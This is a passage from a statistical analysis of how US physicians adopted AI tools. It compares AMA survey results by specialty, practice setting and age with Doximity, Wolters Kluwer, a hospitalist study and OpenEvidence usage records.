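| Specialists | 661 | 65% | 25% | 11% |
| Employees | 776 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| Practice owners | 305 | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| Tech adopters | 525 | 76% | 17% | 7% |
| Tech averse | 556 | 55% | 31% | 14% |

Owners and employees differed by 4 points both in the share who saw an advantage and in the share who saw a disadvantage. The first gap is within sampling error, and the second is right at its edge.

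Only the split by attitude to technology produced a large gap, 21 points, about four times its margin of error. This gap is less informative than one between specialties would be, because people who say they love new technology will usually think well of AI. HealthExec's *AMA takes physicians’ collective temperature on current, planned use of AI* called the "tech averse" group "tech avoiders", though most people in that group take up new technology when their peers do.

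Primary care physicians and specialists differed more over particular tools. The AMA asked how relevant each of the 15 use cases would be to the physician's practice, whether or not the physician used it. Primary care physicians gave higher ratings to 12 of them. These are the widest gaps, with documentation and research summaries for comparison:

| Use case | Relevant to primary care physicians | Relevant to specialists |
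|---|---|---|
| Prediction of health risks, quality gaps and treatment outcomes | 66% | 55% |
| Automation of insurance pre-authorisation | 75% | 65% |
| Draft replies to patient portal messages | 58% | 49% |
| Customer-service chatbot for patients | 56% | 49% |
| Analysis of data from wearable devices | 48% | 41% |
| Surgical simulation and guidance | 26% | 34% |
| Documentation of billing codes, charts and visit notes | 77% | 73% |
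| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 63% | 59% |

The margin of error for these differences is about 6 points. The gaps for risk prediction, pre-authorisation and portal replies are clearly larger than that. They also fit the work of family doctors, who follow the same patients for years and handle much of their paperwork. Specialists were ahead on surgical simulation and, by one point, on assistive diagnosis.

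This is weak evidence that primary care adopted AI faster. Research summaries, the use that has grown most since 2023, had a gap of only 4 points, within sampling error. Pre-authorisation had one of the widest gaps, but the AMA did not publish a figure for its use in 2026. Relevance was also a poor guide to adoption among physicians as a whole, as the growth of research summaries showed.

### Employed and private-practice physicians in 2024

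The only breakdown of adoption comes from Robeznieks, who in May 2025 reported AI use of 72% among employed physicians and 64% among those in private practice. Both figures evidently include physicians who gave the uncertain response, because explicit use was 48% across the whole 2024 sample and an average can't be lower than both of the groups that make it up. The 8-point gap therefore applies to the headline figure, and explicit use in the two groups remains unpublished.

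The names of the two groups are also slightly misleading, because the AMA sorted physicians by the type of organisation they worked in. Private practice meant solo practices and single- or multi-specialty group practices. Employed physicians were those in hospitals, faculty practices, medical schools, ambulatory surgery centres, urgent-care facilities, managed-care organisations and virtual care companies. Under these rules, a salaried doctor in a large group practice counts as private practice, and a surgeon who owns part of a surgery centre counts as employed.

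Such cases are probably common. In the 2026 sample, 49% of physicians worked in solo or group practices, but only 23% of all respondents owned any part of their practice. More than half of the physicians in solo and group practices were therefore not owners.

Robeznieks doesn't give the size of either group, but the published percentages allow an estimate. The figure for the whole sample, 66%, is much closer to the 64% for private practice than to the 72% for employed physicians, so private practice must have been the larger group. If the two groups covered all 1,183 respondents, employed physicians made up at most about 38% of them, allowing for rounding. The figures for customer-service chatbots (12% of employed physicians, 8% in private practice and 10% overall) imply that the share was at least a quarter, which gives a range of roughly 300 to 440 employed physicians.

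Lozovatsky's slides on the same survey list 724 respondents as employed and 307 as practice owners. The AMA evidently used "employed" for two different groups, so the 72% figure probably does not apply to those 724 respondents.

With 300 to 440 employed physicians, the margin of error for the gap is between 5 and 6 points. The gap is probably real, but the true difference could be as small as 2 points or as large as 14.

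The gaps for individual tools were much smaller:

| Use case, 2024 | Employed | Private practice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of billing codes, charts and visit notes | 21% | 22% | −1 |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 20% | 19% | +1 |
| Translation | 16% | 13% | +3 |
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 15% | 12% | +3 |
| Assistive diagnosis | 14% | 11% | +3 |
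| Customer-service chatbot for patients | 12% | 8% | +4 |
| Draft replies to patient portal messages | 10% | 9% | +1 |

With the same estimated group sizes, each of these differences has a margin of error of about 4 to 5 points, and only the chatbot gap is close to that large.

#### Cost and contracts

The AMA attributes the overall gap to money and effort. Lozovatsky told Robeznieks that organisations often pay some of the cost for the physicians they employ and handle the contracts that private practices must negotiate themselves. She expected the gap to shrink as prices fell.

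Keshni Ramnanan is chief medical officer of a Wisconsin group of 30 physicians and 60 nurse practitioners that treats patients in nursing homes. She said the group can't afford the Epic or Cerner records systems that hospitals usually run, which come with more AI tools. Its cheaper system has AI features, but each one costs extra. The group still uses AI for scheduling, billing, faxes and admissions, and to draft visit notes from dictation.

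The figures give little support to the idea that cost is the main obstacle. If it were, employed physicians should have their largest leads in tools that are expensive or need a connection to the records system. Instead, private practice physicians matched them on documentation and nearly matched them on portal replies, while employed physicians had a slightly larger lead in research summaries, for which free tools exist. Sampling error could hide a lead of several points for employed physicians in documentation, so the figures don't refute the cost explanation.

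Specialty could also explain part of the gap. Lozovatsky said that AI had been the standard of care in certain specialties for years. She named radiology, where a physician who misses something on a scan may have to explain why no algorithm checked the image. If such specialties were more common among the employed respondents, they would raise that group's figure regardless of what employers paid for.

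#### Use or uncertainty

Part of the gap may also come from employed physicians who don't know which AI tools their organisation uses. A hospital physician may not know about AI features in software that someone else bought, while a physician who chose and paid for an AI tool will know that the practice has it. This is an inference, since the AMA hasn't published uncertain responses by setting.

The two extreme cases below assume that employed physicians were 30% of the sample. In both of them, the groups have headline figures of 72% and 64%, and the totals match the published results to within a point:

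| | Employed | Private practice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal uncertainty: explicit use | 54% | 46% |
| Equal uncertainty: uncertain responses | 18% | 18% |
| Equal explicit use: explicit use | 48% | 48% |
| Equal explicit use: uncertain responses | 24% | 16% |

Small gaps for individual tools can add up to a larger gap in overall use, so they don't show that explicit use is equal. If translation brings in some extra employed physicians and assistive diagnosis brings in others, the overall gap will be wider than the gap for either tool.

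Across the seven use cases, employed physicians gave 108 ticks per 100 physicians and those in private practice gave 94. If both groups were equally uncertain, users in each would average 2.0 of these use cases. If explicit use were equal, the averages would be about 2.3 for employed users and 2.0 for those in private practice. Both are plausible, but the first doesn't require assuming that employed users do more with AI, so much of the 8-point gap could be real use. Some of that use may be more the organisation's than the physician's, though, since 4 of the 14 extra ticks are for customer-service chatbots.

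The two groups also had similar opinions. In private practice, 57% of physicians said that being the standard of care would lead them to adopt an AI tool, as did 55% of employed physicians. Half of physicians in private practice and 46% of employed physicians expected AI to help with value-based care, in which payment depends partly on results. Ramnanan said this matters more to practices like hers, because showing good results helps them with insurers. Lozovatsky took the small differences as a sign that private practices were keeping up.

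### Training in 2026

The 2026 survey does not repeat the comparison of employed and private-practice physicians, but it does report AI training by setting. Overall, 73% of physicians had received some training, most often from their employer. Of those with training, only 11% reported "a lot of" it from any source, which is about 8% of all physicians.

The AMA reports the share of physicians with any training for three settings (hospital, group practice and solo practice) and two age groups (physicians under 35 and practising physicians over 55). Four of the five shares are between 71% and 79%, and the fifth is 55%. The AMA notes that training varied more between settings than between age groups, so the 55% must belong to a setting. Solo practice is by far the most likely, because solo physicians usually have no employer to provide training. If so, the settings differ by at least 19 points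 and the age groups by at most 8.

The small difference by age is some evidence that older physicians have not missed out on AI training. But the comparison leaves out everyone between 35 and 55, and the under-35 group was probably small, since American physicians often finish their medical training in their thirties and the median respondent had been in practice for 20 years. AI training also doesn't measure adoption, because a physician may take an employer's course and never use the tool, or learn to use a free research tool without a course.

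Almost all physicians (92%) wanted more training. Nearly half (49%) wanted it as part of electronic health record training, 46% wanted to learn on the job, 40% wanted online continuing education, and 32% wanted training when they join an employer. Only 14% wanted training from AI companies. Solo physicians can take online courses, but an employer usually has to arrange record-system training and always has to arrange its own induction. If training follows these preferences, the difference between solo practice and other settings could persist.

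### Whether the mix of respondents moved the totals

For any two groups, the effect of a change in the mix of respondents equals the change in one group's share of the sample multiplied by the gap in AI use between the groups.

The share of respondents who were owners fell from 28% in 2023 to 23% in 2026. The AMA hasn't published owners' AI use, but if they trail other physicians by 8 points, as private practice physicians trail employed ones, their smaller share would account for 0.4 points (0.05 × 8) of the 43-point rise in the headline figure. Even if every other physician used AI and no owner did, the effect would be only 5 points.

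Employed physicians, as Robeznieks defines them, were probably between 25% and 38% of the 2024 sample. In 2026, 33% of the sample worked in hospitals or medical schools, and the employed share could be as high as 50% if it includes the 17% in other or unspecified settings. The share therefore rose by at most 25 points. By the same calculation, that would account for 2 points of the headline figure's 15-point rise over the same period.

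Changes in the mix of specialties surveyed explain little of the growth in AI use. Primary care physicians fell from 39% of respondents in 2023 to 25% in 2026, or to 35% if paediatrics is counted as primary care. If AI use differed by, say, 10 percentage points between primary care physicians and specialists, the 14-point fall would have changed the overall figure by 1.4 points.

Age and years in practice are harder to check, because the AMA didn't publish either for the earlier samples. But the mix of physicians surveyed would have to change implausibly to have a large effect on overall AI use. If younger physicians were 20 percentage points more likely to use AI, their share of the sample would have to rise by 25 points to add 5 points to the total.

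A change in the mix of respondents could explain a larger share of the shift in opinions than of the growth in use, because opinions have changed less. If tech adopters had risen from 49% of respondents to 60%, the 21-point gap between adopters and others in 2023 implies that this alone would have raised the share who see an advantage in AI by 2.3 points, about a fifth of the 11-point rise since 2023. The AMA asked about attitudes to new technology again in 2026 but hasn't published the answers.

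### The tables that are missing

The AMA could answer most of these questions from data it already holds:

| Table the AMA would need to release | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Explicit use, uncertain responses and no reported use by specialty, setting, ownership and years in practice, for each wave, with the number of respondents in each group | Which groups adopted AI fastest |
| The 2026 results regrouped into the specialty and ownership categories of 2023 | Whether the share of primary care physicians really fell |
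| Individual use cases by setting in 2026 | Whether employed physicians lead on tools that an employer has to buy |
| Adoption by setting within each specialty group | Whether the gap between employed and private-practice physicians comes from their specialties |
| Adoption by attitude to new technology | How much a sample that leans towards early adopters raises the total |

The samples are large enough to give useful figures only for broad groups. If the 1,342 physicians who answered the adoption question had the same specialty mix as the full sample, about 335 were in primary care, 175 in surgical specialties and 80 in obstetrics and gynaecology. At 72% use, the margins of error for these groups would be about 5, 7 and 10 percentage points. A single specialty such as cardiology would probably have too few respondents for a useful figure.

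Comparing growth is even harder because it involves four percentages, each with its own sampling error. The gains among primary care physicians and specialists since 2023 would have to differ by about 8 points to exceed the margin of error.

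## How other surveys and usage records compare

Outside evidence fits the AMA's 72% for early 2026 better than its 81% and confirms that physicians took up AI quickly during 2025. Other surveys also report use by specialty and age, which the AMA has not published. They give a fair idea of which groups use AI most, but only weak evidence of where use grew fastest.

### Who collected the figures

Doximity, an online network that includes more than 85% of US physicians, ran the survey most like the AMA's. The company makes AI tools for physicians, including a search service for medical literature, so it benefits when AI looks like a normal part of practice. Its *State of AI in Medicine 2026* (2026) draws on 3,151 members in 15 specialties, who answered in March–April 2025 or between November 2025 and January 2026. They didn't need any experience with AI to take part. Doximity warns that the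 sample is not population-based and that the results may not hold for physicians in general.

Doximity published further results in August 2026, in a report on physicians' pay, and again in November. The pay report drew on a 2025 survey of nearly 23,000 physicians (Doximity, 2026), but the sample that answered about AI may have been a different size.

Two other companies with products to sell have published figures. Wolters Kluwer, which owns the reference service UpToDate, compared doctors' use of generative AI at work in 2025 and 2026. Its summary gives no sample size, countries or survey dates. *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent* (Yesil, 2026) reports results from Elation Health, which sells a records system for primary care, and also gives no sample size.

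In the one academic survey, *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) emailed all 70 clinicians who care for inpatients at one academic hospital. Of the 54 who replied, nine were nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the federally funded *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence's usage records, according to Harvard Medical School. But OpenEvidence employs three of the study's authors.

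| Source | Period | Who | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA, explicit use | January–February 2026 | 1,342 physicians | Incorporating at least one of 17 listed use cases | 72% |
| AMA, headline figure | January–February 2026 | Same physicians | Explicit use, or not knowing what the practice offers | 81% |
| Doximity | March–April 2025 | Members in 15 specialties | "Currently using AI in your practice" | 47% |
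| Doximity | November 2025–January 2026 | Members in 15 specialties | Same question | 63% |
| Doximity | November 2025–January 2026 | Members in 15 specialties | Daily use | about 47% (calculated) |
| Doximity, pay report | Published August 2026 | US physicians | Daily or weekly use, clinical or administrative | 66% |
| Doximity, reported by Vaidya | Published November 2026 | US physicians | Daily use | over 50% |
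| Bagla and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 54 hospital clinicians | Use in clinical work | 67% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 2026 | Doctors | Generative AI at work, at least weekly | 74% |
| Elation Health, reported by Yesil | Late 2026 | Primary care clinicians | Daily use | 75% |
| OpenEvidence records, reported by Nonalgorithmic | January 2024–June 2026 | 556,200 verified physicians | Sending a question to the platform | about 56% of US physicians (calculated) |

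### Any use, weekly use and daily use

Much of the spread in these rates comes from what each source counts. In Wolters Kluwer's 2026 survey, 52% of doctors used generative AI at work at least once a day, 22% at least once a week, 10% at least once a month and 4% a few times a year. The adoption rate is therefore 52%, 74%, 84% or 88%, depending on how often a doctor must use generative AI to be counted.

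The AMA has the lowest threshold for counting a physician as an AI user, since one ticked use case is enough at any frequency. Doximity asks whether physicians are currently using AI in their practice. In its second round, 74% of those who said yes used it daily and 98% at least weekly, according to EMARKETER's *63% of doctors use AI, but adoption drops with age*. Since 63% of respondents used AI, that works out to about 47% of all respondents using it daily and 62% at least weekly.

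Between Doximity's two survey rounds, any current use of AI rose from 47% to 63%, and daily use rose from about 30% (64% of the 47% who used AI in the first round) to about 47%. HIT Consultant (2026) mistakenly reported the figures for any current use as daily use. Doximity reported daily use of 37% across both rounds combined.

Only 2% of Doximity's second-round users used AI less than weekly, compared with about 16% of users in the Wolters Kluwer survey. Perhaps physicians who use AI once a month answer no to Doximity because they don't think of themselves as "currently using" it. The AMA would still count them if they ticked translation or chart summaries on its list. If 84% of the AMA's explicit users were weekly users, as in the Wolters Kluwer survey, weekly use in the AMA sample would be about 61%, almost the same as Doximity's 62%. The 84% comes from a poorly documented survey, but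 the calculation shows that the AMA's 72% and Doximity's 63% could describe the same behaviour.

### 72% or 81%

Doximity's second round ended in January 2026, while the AMA's third survey was under way. Doximity's result, 63%, is 9 points below the AMA's figure for explicit use and 18 points below the AMA's headline figure.

The earlier figures are further apart. The AMA's November 2024 survey found explicit use at 48% and had a headline figure of 66%. Doximity found 47% about five months later. If 66% of physicians had been using AI in late 2024, use would have had to fall by 19 points over the winter to match Doximity's figure, but all the other evidence suggests that use grew.

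The two organisations' results for individual tools are also similar. In Doximity's second round, 35% of physicians used AI for literature search and 29% used an AI scribe or similar voice-based tool. The AMA's figures for its nearest categories were 39% for research summaries and 28% for documentation. Because the results for the main uses are so close, the 9-point gap in overall use is probably due more to the wording of the questions than to large differences between the respondents.

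Both surveys could still overstate use while agreeing with each other, because both are open to the same self-selection.

The hospitalist study is less affected by this problem because 77% of the people invited took part. Of the 54 who replied, 36 (67%) used AI in their clinical work. The rate for the whole group would be 51% if none of the 16 nonrespondents used it and 74% if all of them did. Linear interpolation between the AMA's last two surveys gives about 64% for explicit use at that time. However, a single hospital can't confirm a national figure, and two-thirds of the respondents were within six years of finishing training.

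The Wolters Kluwer survey provides the best argument for a figure above 81%, since only 9% of the doctors it surveyed said they never used generative AI at work. But 44% of them used AI scribes, far above the 28% or 29% that the AMA and Doximity found for similar tools. Its respondents may have been keener on AI, lived in other countries or answered later in the year. Without those details, the survey is weak evidence about American physicians in January.

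These surveys can't show whether the physicians who were unsure in the AMA survey used AI, because none reports a comparable answer. For early 2026, 72% is the better estimate of the share of physicians who used AI for anything at work, and about 62% is a better estimate of the share who used it every week.

A stronger test would need a probability sample, in which every physician has a known chance of selection, and a published response rate and weighting. None of the surveys in the table documents such a design. Doximity's sample also leaves out large parts of the profession. Its 15 specialties include urology but not general surgery, orthopaedics, radiology, emergency medicine, anaesthesiology, or obstetrics and gynaecology.

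### Growth during 2025

Doximity's figure rose from 47% to 63% between two rounds about eight and a half months apart, or 1.9 points a month. Between the AMA's last two surveys, explicit use grew by 1.7 points a month and the headline figure by 1.1.

Checking whether sampling error could hide the difference requires the size of each round, but Doximity's report gives only the total of 3,151 responses. EMARKETER and TechTarget's *Survey* wrongly assign all of them to the second round. The pooled rate of 54% is somewhat closer to the first round's 47% than to the second's 63%, which implies roughly 1,770 physicians in the first round and 1,380 in the second. With that split, the margin of error for the 16-point rise is about 3.4 points, which puts the monthly rate of increase between 1.5 and 2.3 points. The AMA's rate for explicit use falls within that range, but its headline rate doesn't.

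A change in the mix of specialties could have added slightly to the rise. The gap between the highest and lowest specialties was 18 points, so moving even a fifth of the sample from the lowest to the highest would have added less than 4 points.

In Doximity's survey, literature search grew more than any other listed use, from 22% to 35%, while voice-based documentation rose from 20% to 29%. The AMA also found that research summaries gained far more than documentation. The two surveys used different questionnaires, and both support the view that looking up information drove much of the growth in 2025.

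### What OpenEvidence's records add

Physicians answering surveys can forget what they used, misjudge how often they used it or fail to recognise it as AI. Usage records avoid these problems. They also cover everyone who used the product, including those who wouldn't answer a survey, and show use month by month.

The *JAMA* study defined use as sending the platform a question. *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (Yesil, 2026) reports 271 million questions over two and a half years. Average monthly questions per active user rose from 18.0 to 39.5.

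The United States has roughly a million physicians, so the 556,200 in the study are about 56% of the profession. That figure counts any physician who asked even one question between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly use is a better match for "currently", and 703,265 clinicians were active in June 2026. The study included 395,808 clinicians who were not physicians. Even if all of them were active that month, at least 307,457 physicians were too, or about 31% of the profession. If physicians made up the same share of June's users as of all users, about 411,000 were active, or 41%.

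That is close to the 39% of physicians who told the AMA in early 2026 that they used AI for research summaries. The two figures are five months apart and the AMA's covers all such tools, so the true figure in January could have been somewhat lower or higher. But nothing in the records suggests that the AMA greatly exaggerated this kind of use.

These figures cast doubt on the company's own claims. The AMA cited a company figure of about 40% for daily use, but even monthly use was probably only about 40% in June 2026. In beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, a repost of an NBC News report, company representatives said that about 650,000 US doctors actively used the platform. That is almost 94,000 more than the study found over its entire period. The study may have left out some accounts, or the company may have defined "use" or "doctor" more loosely.

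The company's figures for questions are more consistent. Multiplying June's active users by 39.5 questions each gives about 28 million questions, close to the 30 million the company reported for May.

#### What one platform misses

A physician who uses an AI scribe all day but never opens OpenEvidence doesn't appear in its records. The records also miss people who consult ChatGPT or another chatbot instead. Martyniuk and McNeil note that OpenEvidence has a public version that requires no account.

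OpenEvidence has publicised a randomised study of 101 physicians in which one group could use any tool they liked to work through clinical cases. That group used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their responses and all other outside AI tools combined for 19.8%. If that pattern held in daily practice, OpenEvidence's records would exclude nearly half of physicians' use of outside AI tools. In the hospitalist study, by contrast, 28 of the 36 users named OpenEvidence as their platform and four named ChatGPT.

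OpenEvidence's growth also combines new customers who had never used AI at work with those who switched from a general chatbot. The second group raises the company's numbers without changing the adoption rate.

The records also do not show what physicians did with the answers. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) quotes the editorial that accompanied the study, which pointed out that the researchers could not separate questions asked during a visit from those asked for preparation or general study. The researchers also did not assess whether the answers were correct.

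### Which specialties use AI most

In Doximity's survey, with both rounds pooled, neurologists had the highest rate of AI use at 64%, followed by gastroenterology at 61%, internal medicine at 60%, family medicine and cardiology at 58%, and oncology at 57%. TechTarget reports that the lowest rates were 46% in dermatology and 47% in psychiatry and rehabilitation medicine. The 64% for neurology comes from the web edition of the report; the PDF edition gives 61%.

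With an average of 210 physicians per specialty, each rate has a margin of error of almost 7 points, and the difference between two specialties has a margin of more than 9. Neurology is probably ahead of dermatology, but the top six specialties could be in any order.

Pooling the rounds can also distort comparisons between specialties, because overall use rose by 16 points from the first round to the second. Suppose two specialties used AI equally at each date, but 70% of one specialty's respondents answered in the second round, compared with 20% of the other's. Their pooled rates would be 58% and 50%.

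The August survey covered some specialties that the earlier one did not. Today's Hospitalist's *How physicians think AI will boost productivity, compensation* reports that 66% of primary care physicians and 58% of surgeons used AI at least weekly. Use was highest among nonsurgical specialists, according to Becker's ASC Review's *The uneasy truce between physicians and AI in 2026* (2026). These results are the most direct evidence available on how AI use differs by specialty, which the AMA's totals do not show.

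The OpenEvidence study shows much wider gaps between specialties. Its use ratio compares each specialty's share of activity on the platform with its share of the workforce. Yesil gives the ratio as 2.00 for oncology and haematology, 1.88 for internal medicine and 1.80 for family medicine. Radiology and orthopaedics had ratios of 0.24, and ophthalmology had 0.23.

These ratios must reflect how much physicians use OpenEvidence as well as how many use it, because more than half of all physicians have used it and no specialty could have twice that share. Common Sense Family Doctor describes the ratios as shares of the questions submitted. A specialty with a low ratio may have few users, or many who seldom ask questions.

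One product's records can be misleading about how much a specialty uses AI. Radiology is near the bottom in OpenEvidence's records, but AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports that radiologists were among the highest users of AI in Doximity's August results. Much of the AI they use is presumably in software that reads scans, and OpenEvidence, a service for looking up treatments, is little help with that.

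About 70% of surgeons' questions concerned nonsurgical topics, which suggests a similar explanation. Surgeons seem to use the tool mostly for the medical side of their patients' care. Emergency physicians asked 88% of their questions about topics outside their specialty, compared with 35% for oncologists.

Doximity and TechTarget don't give enough information to rank specialties by growth in overall AI use. Doximity's report has charts comparing 2025 and 2026 by specialty, but only for literature search and ambient note-taking, and the accompanying text doesn't identify which specialties gained most. TechTarget reports only that neurologists and gastroenterologists led in both uses, while urologists, paediatricians and dermatologists were the least likely to use AI for either. These levels of use don't show how fast use grew. Neurology could have started from a high base and risen slowly,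 and psychiatry could have doubled its use and still be near the bottom.

### Age, career stage and workplace

Younger physicians use AI more in every source that reports age, although the size of the gap varies:

| Age group | Doximity, currently using AI (two rounds pooled, 2025–26) | Today's Hospitalist, using AI at least weekly (August 2026 results) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and under | 61% | not given |
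| 30s | 57% | 73% |
| 40s | 57% | 66% |
| 50s | 55% | 59% |
| 60s | lower, not given | 52% |

AI use was 2 percentage points higher among physicians in their thirties than among those in their fifties in the pooled survey, and 14 points higher in the August results. Frequency of use explains little of this difference, since almost all the AI users in Doximity's second round used it every week. The gap may be larger in the August results because younger physicians took up AI faster over the following months, or because those results covered more specialties, some of which may have larger age gaps. This is the closest available evidence that growth rates differed by age, and it is only suggestive.

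OpenEvidence's records show that use skews strongly towards early-career physicians. Physicians within ten years of graduation had a use ratio of 2.54, and residents and fellows had 1.84. The ratio includes how much each person uses the tool, so a resident who looks up 10 things a day counts for far more than an older colleague who looks up one.

Bagla and colleagues expected younger hospitalists to use AI more but found no significant difference. In their sample of 54, 80% of those aged 35 or under used AI, compared with 59% of the rest. That 21-point gap has a margin of error of about 24 points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

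There is less evidence on how employer support affects AI use. In the hospitalist study, seven of the 18 who didn't use AI cited a lack of hospital approval or integration with the records system as a reason, while 14 said they preferred other resources such as PubMed, a database of medical research.

Elation reported 75% daily use among independent practices, but it may have surveyed its own customers, whose records system came with AI built in. If so, the result is weak evidence about practices that have to buy AI separately. The figure can't be compared with the 8-point lead the AMA found for employed physicians in 2024, so it doesn't show that independent practices have caught up with hospitals. The evidence on rural medicine is anecdotal. The New York Times reports that doctors in smaller practices, especially rural ones, say OpenEvidence has won them over.

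### Since February 2026

Doximity's figures suggest that the number of physicians using AI has grown more slowly since the AMA's third survey. Weekly use rose from about 62% around the turn of the year to 66% in the August results. Daily use rose from about 47% to more than half in November.

The August figure probably understates the growth, because it includes surgeons, most of whom the earlier survey left out. If surgeons made up a fifth of the August sample, for example, the rate among other physicians would have been 68%, still a rise of only 6 points. Slower growth would not be surprising, since most of the physicians who were easily persuaded had already started.

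Use per person seems to have grown much faster. Questions to OpenEvidence nearly doubled in the six months to May 2026, according to the company. Elation found that daily use among primary care clinicians rose from 45% in mid-2025 to 75% in late 2026, and that 92% used AI at least weekly. Another AMA survey that counted only whether physicians used AI at all would miss much of this change.

Employers have started to respond. The New York Times reports that Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, said in March it would add a link to OpenEvidence inside patients' electronic records, though OpenEvidence would not receive patient data. Many other physicians use the tool without their employer's knowledge. *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit* (Yesil, 2026) reports that only 28% of respondents to Doximity's November survey had clear workplace policies on AI, although three in four had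 caught errors in its output.

Some physicians also feel pressure to use AI. In Doximity's August results, a fifth said AI had already raised expectations of their productivity, and another 42% were concerned that it would, according to *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026). In the same results, 39% said skill with AI played some part in hiring or promotion in their specialty.
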